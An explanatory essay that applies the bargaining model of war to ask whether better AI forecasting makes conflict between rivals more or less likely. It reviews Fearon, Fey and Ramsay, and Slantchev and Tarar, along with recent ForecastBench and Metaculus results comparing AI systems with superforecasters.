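# Does better AI forecasting cause or prevent conflict between rivals?

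## Why would rational rivals fight, and what has information to do with it?

AI forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate the likelihood of future events, such as the outcome of a war, a rival government's next move, or the year in which a competitor will finish a new technology. Governments and companies can give these estimates to the people who decide whether to negotiate, threaten or attack. An AI adviser is a system that informs these decisions, and it may forecast events, assess a rival or recommend an action. Whether its advice makes a fight more or less likely depends on why rivals fight, a question many political scientists study using the bargaining model of war.

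The model builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 claim that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. The political scientist James Fearon gave it its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which addresses why two sides would fight when both know beforehand that they will lose lives and money. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to accept those terms at the start. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from a settlement that both preferred. It is not enough to say that one side expected to gain from fighting, or that no world government stood in the way. Fearon notes that economists who study lawsuits face the same puzzle, since two parties who both pay for a trial could have settled and split the savings. The reasoning therefore also applies to rivals other than states.

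### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are dividing a good worth 1, such as a disputed province. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes all of it. Whoever wins, A loses c_A from the fighting and B loses c_B, measured in the same units. On average, war therefore leaves A with p − c_A and B with 1 − p − c_B. A prefers peace if its share is above p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c_B. Any share for A between those two numbers is better than war for both sides, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total amount that war would destroy.

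If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1 of the province's value, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Such a split exists even if A starts out badly dissatisfied. If A now has only 0.3 of the province, it would gain by attacking, but B would rather hand over another 0.25 and keep 0.45 than fight for an expected 0.3.

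Fearon's result needs three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it; neither leader likes gambling for its own sake; and the good can be split finely. The cost terms measure the pain of war relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares more about the province has a lower c even if it would lose just as many soldiers. The model therefore represents greater resolve, meaning willingness to suffer more over the matter in dispute, as a lower c.

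### How hidden knowledge leads to war

Now suppose the two sides disagree about the odds. A believes it would win with probability 0.7, while B puts A's chance at only 0.4. A wants at least 0.6 of the province and B will concede at most 0.5, so they can't reach a deal, although a neutral observer who knew the true odds could name several. Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, here 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. A deal is still possible if the optimism is small. If B put A's chance at 0.6, the sum would be 1.1 and any share for A between 0.6 and 0.7 would suit both. Mutual optimism rules out a deal only when the excess over one is larger than the combined costs of war, here 0.2.

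Fearon finds this pattern in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Through 1903 Russia refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, largely because the Tsar and his advisers did not believe that Japan would dare to fight. Much of the gap between the two sides' estimates came from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Japanese leaders knew how far a decade of reform had improved their army, and their intelligence service understood Russian forces in the region well. Fearon holds that two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate, so only private information could make them disagree. Scholars dispute whether real leaders disagree for that reason or because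 they reason badly.

Rivals can also go to war when they agree about the odds. Suppose again that p is 0.6 and A's cost is 0.1, but that A does not know how much B cares about the outcome. A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A resolute B (cost 0.05) will accept any demand up to 0.65, and an irresolute B (cost 0.3) will accept any demand up to 0.9.

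| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.05 | If B's cost is 0.3 | A's average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts; A gets 0.65 | B accepts; A gets 0.65 | 0.65 | none |
| 0.9 | B fights; A expects 0.5 | B accepts; A gets 0.9 | 0.70 | one half |
| Fitted to B's known cost | B accepts 0.65 | B accepts 0.9 | 0.775 | none |

A does better on average by demanding 0.9, so a rational A accepts an even chance of war without having misjudged anything. Fearon shows more generally that, under broad conditions and as long as A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand carries some risk of war. If A knew B's cost, there would be no war, and A would gain 0.075 on average, the expected cost of the war avoided. B would gain nothing, because a resolute B ends up with 0.35 and an irresolute B with 0.1 whether A knows B's cost or gambles.

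Partial knowledge prevents war less reliably. The gamble is worthwhile for A whenever it thinks the chance that B is irresolute is above 0.375. Suppose A first estimates that chance at 0.3 and so makes the safe demand. An adviser then reports, on good grounds, that the chance is 0.5, and A now gambles by demanding 0.9. Even if the report is perfectly calibrated, meaning that half of all rivals who fit the description do give way, it has raised the chance of war from zero to 0.5.

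### Why the two sides cannot simply tell each other

B could announce how much it cares. But an irresolute B that passes for a resolute one keeps 0.35 of the province instead of 0.1, so both kinds of B would make the same announcement, and A would learn nothing from it. This gain from making a rival misjudge one's strength or resolve is the incentive to misrepresent. Fearon proves that when words cost nothing, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. (The proof leaves aside cases in which A picks its demands at random.)

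Germany's leaders reasoned much this way in July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin.

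A rival can trust a signal only if sending it involves a sacrifice or risk that would deter a bluffer. To send such signals, states mobilise troops, build weapons, sign alliances, or make public threats that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. In Fearon's account, the signals that best deter bluffers often create a real danger of war, so a state may have to run that danger to prove it is not bluffing.

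A country can sometimes prove its strength more easily than its resolve. In *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) imagine a country that wins a war three times in four if it is strong and one time in four if it is weak. Its rival cannot tell which it is, so a weak country can pretend to be strong and get any offer that would satisfy a strong one. If war would do little damage, the rival would rather fight than make such a generous offer every time. A strong country can avoid this problem if it can demonstrate its strength. Once the strongest countries do so, the next strongest have a reason to do the same, and so on until only the weakest have no reason to. Jackson and Morelli think this is one reason countries hold military parades and test nuclear weapons publicly.

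But when an advantage depends on surprise or secrecy, a side that reveals it in bargaining often cannot use it in a war. In 1904, Japan could hardly have explained its plan to convince Russia that it could win, because the explanation would have spoiled the plan.

### Commitment problems

Fearon's other main mechanism, the commitment problem, can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. A deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. No authority can hold states to their agreements the way courts within a country can hold people to their contracts. Fearon describes three situations in which this problem leads to war.

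In one of them, power is shifting. Suppose A is weak today and will be strong in a few years. B could accept the present division if it lasted, but a stronger A will be able to demand more, and B will have to concede it. A may promise restraint, but B has little reason to rely on the promise because A will have every reason to break it once it is stronger. If B's expected decline is large compared with the losses it would suffer by fighting, B does better to attack now. This is a preventive attack, one that a side makes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. On Fearon's account, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A to invade. The two sides may agree completely about the odds of winning now and later, and their agreement is part of the reason B attacks.

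Rivals may also fight when striking first helps. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the earlier example, p was 0.6 and each side's costs were 0.1. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.05, A needs at least 0.55 to stay peaceful and B will concede at most 0.65, so the bargaining range is half as wide. If the advantage is 0.15, A needs 0.65 but B will concede only 0.55, so no division keeps both from attacking. An attack is preemptive if a side makes it because it believes that its rival is about to attack and that striking first helps. Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first often causes wars alone, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, which leaves less room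 for every other kind of mistake.

The remaining situation is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) shows that if each small concession adds only a little to the rival's strength, the weaker side keeps giving ground and no war occurs. War can occur only if a single concession, such as a mountain pass or a river line, would abruptly change the military balance.

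In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces all three situations to a large and rapid shift in the balance of power. Even the gunslingers' situation fits, because a side that holds its fire gives the other the advantage of shooting first.

Powell also concludes, contrary to the earlier examples, that learning brings war closer if two rivals would fight even with full knowledge of each other. In the 1930s Britain and France were deeply uncertain about what Hitler wanted, and they made repeated concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that they faced a man they were unwilling to satisfy. This growing confidence, rather than any remaining doubt, made war more likely.

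Private information and the commitment problem can rarely be separated cleanly in historical cases, but *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) describes laboratory experiments that switched them on and off. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. Laboratory volunteers are not governments, but the results suggest that removing secrets may achieve little when the main problem is a rival's growing power.

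### What the model leaves out

Some disputes appear to leave no room for compromise because the thing at stake can't be divided. In 1870, for example, France and Prussia fell out over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts that such a case could in principle produce a rational war, but gives it little weight because most disputes have many parts and states can add money or other concessions to even out a bargain. They could even draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell adds that a lottery with the same odds as the war would give both sides the same chances without the destruction. The obstacle is then again a commitment problem, because the loser might refuse to honour the draw.

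The model also treats each side as one person who bears all the consequences of its decisions, but leaders often don't. As Jackson and Morelli point out, a leader may face fewer risks than the citizens and expect more of the glory. In the worked example, if A's leader bears none of the 0.1 that A loses by fighting, the range of shares that both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7. If the leader also gains a private benefit from fighting worth more than 0.1, no such share remains. Better forecasts wouldn't change this, since the leader may already know everything. Jackson and Morelli also set aside wars driven by anger, such as those fought purely for revenge, and leaders who can't bargain because they believe they are carrying out a divine command. Their survey adds disputes among three or more countries, where any agreement may leave two of them with a reason to gang up on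 a third.

Rivals may also disagree about how a war would go simply through error, because war is complicated and competent analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon leaves such errors out of his theory but suspects that they may explain more disagreements about military strength than private information does. Under the theory of private information, leaders should become less confident of winning when a rival stands firm, but he knew of no clear case in which they had.

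In *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, a guide to the model for military officers, Johnson (2026) reports the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner's objection that the model predicts wars badly, partly because leaders and analysts read the same signals differently. Johnson also cites Erik Gartzke's defence that the model shows when war is more or less likely, though Gartzke concedes that nobody can use it to predict a particular war.

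### Three things a better forecast could be about

"Better forecasting" can mean a better estimate of who would win, which in the model is p. If both sides receive and believe it, mutual optimism fades and they can again see a bargaining range. Much depends on whether both do. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret, for example through military exercises or weapons tests, before a rival makes it an offer. When learning is very expensive, neither side knows the state's strength, the rival offers what war is worth to the state on average, and peace holds. When learning is cheap, the state always learns, and it fights if it turns out to be stronger than the offer allows for. The risk of war is highest when the cost is in between. An AI adviser that lowered the cost of learning from very high to moderate could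 therefore create a risk of war that was absent when neither side knew the state's strength.

It can also mean a better estimate of what a rival wants or hides, such as its resolve, secret capabilities or plans. In the calculated-risk example, complete knowledge of this kind eliminated war, but partial knowledge could start one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026) proves that in some games an informed AI leaves the side it is trying to help worse off, because the rival knows the AI is informed and suspects that it is hiding something when it stays silent.

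Better forecasting can also mean predicting more accurately how power will shift, such as what p will be in five years. This kind of accuracy can make war more or less likely. An accurate forecast that the balance will hold removes a reason to attack, but an accurate forecast that a rival is about to pull far ahead gives the declining side a reason to strike while it still can. Sharing that forecast with the rival does not make the rival's promises more reliable.

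## How well does AI forecast the things rivals need to know?

In the bargaining model, rivals would like to forecast who would win a war, what the other side wants or hides, and how power will shift. Researchers have mostly tested AI on different questions, about public events that resolve within months, such as elections, interest-rate decisions and company results. On those questions, the best AI systems were clearly less accurate than the best human forecasters in mid-2025, but about as accurate in late 2026.

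### ForecastBench

The usual human standard for AI forecasting is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, compares AI systems with superforecasters in a public test called ForecastBench. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any system's training data.

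Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series, and half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025 that concern conflict. One dataset question, based on ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. One market question was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel between June and the end of September.

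The institute starts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters do best on average by reporting their real estimate. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty and converts the average into the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and answering 50% every time scores 50%.

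Harford reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. Someone could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, so both superforecasters and AI systems are well short of perfect foresight.

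The claim of parity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several language models. Its p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The test therefore found no statistically significant difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment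 about one-off events.

### The dispute over parity

The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering later questions, so the comparison depends on how well the institute adjusts for question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, criticizes the comparison on this ground in *Not So Fast*. It adds that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although earlier trials had found that teams beat individuals. The human sample is also small. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters and only 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026.

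The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in October Harford reported that it was gathering more human forecasts. Until it publishes those results, the better evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose FutureEval tournaments have people and AI systems, or bots, forecast the same questions at the same time.

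In Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then combined each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. The professionals' combined forecast beat the bots' by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point win to a 2.37-point loss. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. Metaculus scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the lower scorer gave the true outcome roughly 18% less probability than the higher scorer did, and a 1.25-point gap means about 1% less.

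*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two equally skilled groups (p = 0.935).

These results address most of the complaint that the human scores were out of date. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but that lead has since disappeared. Good Judgment's point about teamwork still stands, because the median of ten people's forecasts may differ from the forecast they would make after arguing over the evidence. Individual professionals also remain hard to beat. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in Spring, and four did in Summer.

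A government that buys forecasting bots also has to choose them well, because it would do much worse by averaging whatever systems it could find. In Summer, the combined forecast of all 274 entrants trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of human entrants. The AI company Preseen came third in Spring 2026, and on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

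Even if human forecasters still have some lead, AI forecasts are far cheaper. Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The fifteen top prize-winners in the Fall 2025 bot tournament spent about $1.40 per question, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

### What the systems add to the market price

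A second objection, which bears more directly on rivals, is that ForecastBench's market questions give forecasters a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that the forecasts of one leading model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus therefore asked how many forecasters had done better than the market price. Of the 527 with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. The benchmark's own baseline models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by copying the price.

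Many of the questions also leave little to forecast. The price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of them. The question about India and Pakistan was in a round dated 28 September and covered a period ending on 30 September, so almost all of the evidence was already available.

The Financial Times ran a related test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on the same decisions, partly by keeping their forecasts steady when the market overreacted, as traders did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

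An accurate AI forecast is useful even if it relies on market prices. But those prices are reliable only when many informed people trade on a question, and nobody runs such a market on a rival's secret war plan or unannounced AI model. An AI adviser would have to forecast these without the market prices that help it score well on public questions.

### What will they do if we act?

Governments and companies often need to know how a rival would respond to a particular move. This calls for a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely Y is if they do X. Several companies already sell AI forecasts of this kind. But around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted for his November 2026 piece expected gradual improvement and thought the systems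 were still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess whether they beat an average intelligent person. The institute expected better measurements within months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose half of all crises are dangerous and half are mild. In dangerous crises, the rival attacks 50% of the time if a state does nothing and 40% of the time if it mobilises its army. In mild ones, the figures are 5% and 4%. Mobilising therefore lowers the risk in both kinds of crisis. But if states mobilise in 90% of dangerous crises and only 10% of mild ones, attacks will follow about 36% of mobilisations and less than 10% of decisions to do nothing. Both percentages would be accurate, but a leader who took them as advice would not mobilise and would face a higher risk of attack.

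The leader needs a causal forecast, an estimate of what mobilising would change if everything else stayed the same. Alexander describes one approach, making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

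Such studies are hard to run because no one can rerun history. The institute's researchers get round this with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure the effect, then compare it with an AI system's forecast. The method could show how much less accurate a system is on causal questions than on ordinary ones. Applying that result to real governments would mean assuming that the difference in accuracy stays the same.

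### Hidden evidence and rare wars

De Neufville thinks the greatest advantage of AI forecasters is how much research they can do. In half an hour, a language model can do work that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels.

All of that material was public, and a rival tries to keep the most important evidence about its strength and plans secret. A system might still infer some of what the rival is hiding from procurement notices, job advertisements or shipping records, but high scores on publicly documented events are weak evidence that it could. A government can also give the system its own secret intelligence, but the forecast will then depend on how good that intelligence is and whether the rival has planted any of it.

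The outbreak of war poses a different problem because it is rare. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that has a 2% chance of happening. Suppose war between two rivals has the same chance each year, and one forecaster always answers 2% while another always answers 0%. In every peaceful year, the second gets the better Brier score, 0 against 0.0004 (lower is better). The first does better only if war breaks out, scoring 0.9604 against 1. The chance of twenty peaceful years in a row is about 67%, so after two decades the forecaster who answered 0% will probably have the better record.

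Metaculus found that 38% of prize-winners in Fall 2025 also limited how low or high their bots' probabilities could go, probably because a single overconfident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. These limits make sense in a tournament, but a bot that never goes below 1% would give the same forecast for nuclear war whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%, a hundredfold difference.

Conflict data offer more cases to learn from. VIEWS, a system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Most deaths in such data come from wars already under way, and last month's toll predicts next month's well. A system can therefore forecast conflict deaths or riots well but be unable to identify the month when two rivals at peace will start fighting, which a military warning system would also have to do.

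Researchers could instead test AI systems on the outbreaks of past wars, but Metaculus distrusts tests on events that are already over. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search tool may return a page written after the event, so "predicting" the war of 1914 would show very little about its ability to forecast. Telling the model to pretend that it doesn't know the outcome does not solve this problem.

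### Forecasts of AI progress

Rivals who expect AI to shift the balance of power need to forecast AI itself, which skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compares forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament with figures from the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Epoch's figures were also estimates, so the gap alone does not prove who was right.

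Later forecasting errors are easier to judge. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI had solved one of these famous mathematical problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of November.

Predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters were also too late. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver estimated that it would take 10 to 15 years. The institute's trend line projected parity in November 2026, and Kučinskas and colleagues later moved the date to May 2027, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. In July 2026, early in that interval, the institute announced that AI had likely reached parity.

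Alexander reports that some experts see no special failure in these misses. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and forecasts about AI tend to fail together because one unexpected advance can make many of them wrong. But the misses he describes are all in the same direction. If that pattern continues, two rivals who consult the best available systems could agree about how fast AI will advance and both be wrong.

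Forecasts of a rival's power also look years ahead, but AI forecasting has only a short record. The Spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May 2026. A system that matched the professionals that year will have no five-year record until 2031, so a leader who uses it now to judge whether a rival will be stronger in 2031 is extrapolating from its accuracy over a few months.

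## If both sides forecast better, will they agree on who would win?

The hope that better forecasts prevent wars draws heavily on the work of the historian Geoffrey Blainey. In *The Causes of War*, he argued that war usually follows a diplomatic crisis that the two sides cannot settle because they "have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power." When both sides rate their own power highly, the result is mutual optimism. Anything that brings their estimates closer together should therefore make war less likely.

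The forecasts would not have to be perfect. In the earlier example, a deal was still possible if the two sides' estimates of A's chance differed by up to 0.2. If both estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, they can't differ by more than 0.2. The more destructive a war would be, the larger the errors can be with a deal still possible.

If rivals agreed on the odds, each would also have less need to know how much the other cares. If both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, giving A 0.6 of the good is better than war for both of them, however low their costs of fighting. A might still gamble by demanding more, but a safe demand exists. When the odds are uncertain, there may be no division that is safe in every case. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2010), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay reach a similar conclusion for crisis bargaining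 in general. They find that uncertainty about a rival's costs may do relatively little harm to peace talks, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Her essay "Racing Toward Clarity" appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

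Kreps expects AGI itself to reduce this uncertainty. A government could use it to simulate how sanctions would affect its own economy, what a blockade would do to a rival's domestic politics, or whether a local conflict would spread. If rivals could run these simulations in a shared environment, they would have a common estimate of a move's likely consequences, even if they still wanted different things. She concludes that a fast and fairly open path to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one.

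### Better forecasts from secret and shared data

A shared environment is very different from two governments that each improve their own forecasts in secret. Suppose A and B look evenly matched, but each army is equally likely to be strong or weak. A's true chance of winning is 0.5 if the armies are equally strong, 0.8 if only A's is strong, and 0.2 if only B's is strong. War again lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

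The table shows what the two sides would believe if both armies were strong. The last column gives the average Brier score over all possible combinations of armies, and lower scores are better.

| What the sides know | A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows about either army | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.25 for both |
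| A knows about its own army | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.2275 for A, 0.25 for B |
| Each knows about its own army | 0.65 | 0.35 | none | 0.2275 for both |
| Both know about both armies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.205 for both |

If only A improves its forecasts, by having an AI adviser study its own exercises and supply records, the bargaining range shrinks to a quarter of its former width. B doesn't know this and may offer A half of the good, which A would have accepted before but now won't. The range can also disappear if only A learns the state of both armies. If A finds that only its own army is strong, it puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and wants at least 0.7 of the good, while B still believes the odds are even and will concede at most 0.6.

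If both sides improve their forecasts using their own secret data, both become more accurate on average, but they can no longer agree when both armies are strong, which happens a quarter of the time. Each has then learned a fact that favours itself and lacks one that favours its rival. When both armies are weak, secret knowledge makes both sides pessimistic, and the range of settlements they would both accept widens to between 0.25 and 0.75. This makes that crisis easier to settle, but it does not help rivals who meet when both are strong.

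If the two sides share their data, they agree on the true odds whatever the state of the armies, and the bargaining range is always 0.2 wide. Their forecasts are also the most accurate in this example, so sharing data removes any trade-off between accuracy and agreement. But a government often most wants to hide the strongest evidence about its army.

### Can rivals learn from each other's willingness to fight?

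In the example with secret data, neither side asks why the other is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) argues that rational leaders would ask, and that the answer would prevent the war.

They illustrate this with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. A 4 beats more numbers than it loses to, so Alice might think it is good enough to play. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so her 4 could at best tie, and she would still pay the fee. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 could also at best tie. That leaves only the 6s, and two 6s tie and lose both players the fee, so Alice and Bob never play, whatever they roll.

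In the same way, if A sees that B is ready to fight and knows that only a strong B would be, A should lower its estimate of its own chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.5. B should do the same, and the bargaining range then returns without either side revealing a secret.

Fey and Ramsay's general proof starts by supposing that both sides know war is about to happen and that each expects to gain more from it than from a settlement. On average over the situations in which war would occur, A's chance of winning must then exceed A's share of the settlement by at least A's costs of war, and the same must hold for B. Together, the two chances must exceed the two shares by at least the combined costs. That is impossible when war is costly, because the chances add up to one and so do the shares. Rational leaders would know that their expectations can't both be right.

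The proof assumes common priors, meaning that the two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds even if leaders ignore bad news or fail to draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. It fails if leaders rule out the situation they are actually in, for example by treating their own defeat as impossible.

It also assumes that war requires both sides to stand firm and that either can get a settlement instead, on terms that don't depend on who asked for it. Fey and Ramsay compare this to a hotline that stays open until the fighting starts. In their example, asking for talks can put a side at a disadvantage. Two evenly matched sides split the good if both negotiate, but if only one negotiates, the other takes everything. As long as war costs each side less than half the value of the good, both stand firm and fight, even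 if they know everything about each other.

An AI adviser would have to make the inference that Alice makes. If it estimates the odds only from troop numbers, equipment and terrain, it will still give A a 65% chance after B has shown that it is ready to fight. Human leaders have often failed to make this inference. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, a step certain to start a European war, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated, although one side's enthusiasm should have worried the other. Fey and Ramsay suspect that such cases have a different cause, and they quote the German general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought Germany had to fight before Russia became stronger. If they are right, a better estimate of the odds in 1914 would have done little to prevent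 the war.

### The reply from bargaining

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay's model allows one side to impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. Suppose two states have an equal chance of winning a disputed good worth 1, and each would lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. A proposed settlement gives the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second would do better by fighting, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first can prevent war by choosing to negotiate. Both sides already know all the facts in this example, so the peace can't be due to anything they have inferred about each other.

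In the standard bargaining model, a dissatisfied state can attack if it dislikes an offer. Slantchev and Tarar show that optimism can cause war in this model through the gamble described earlier, in which a state risks a large demand because it thinks its rival is probably weak. In their basic version, war occurs only when both sides are optimistic in this sense.

Fey and Ramsay had answered that the two sides are no longer mutually optimistic when the fighting starts, because the rival has revealed its strength by refusing the offer, and the other side would now like to make a better one. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this holds only if the rival has two possible levels of strength. They give an example with three, in which the rival's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.1. The lowest share the rival will accept is therefore 0.15, 0.4 or 0.65, depending on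 its strength.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is strong, a 33% chance that it is middling and a 37% chance that it is weak. Its best first offer is 0.15. If the rival refuses, the state can rule out a weak rival, and the chance that it faces a strong one rises to 48%. But offering 0.65 is worthwhile only if that chance is above 56%, so the state would next offer 0.4. A strong rival would refuse this too. The state has learned correctly from the first refusal but is still too optimistic to offer 0.65, which would guarantee peace.

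Slantchev and Tarar also question whether bargaining resembles a bet. Someone who offers a bet must like the odds, because a person with a poor chance of winning gains nothing by offering. In a crisis, however, a weak state may threaten war in the hope that the other side will make concessions rather than fight. Apparent readiness to fight is therefore much weaker evidence of strength than readiness to bet, unless an AI adviser can tell a bluff from a real threat.

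Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. They are arguing against mutual optimism as a complete explanation, and they accept that private information can cause war in other ways, so two governments' secret forecasts could still lead to war. Slantchev and Tarar's model is closer to most crises, because real attackers don't need their victim's consent. Two governments that keep their AI forecasts to themselves can't count on each other's behaviour to make those forecasts agree.

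### If they share the data but read it differently

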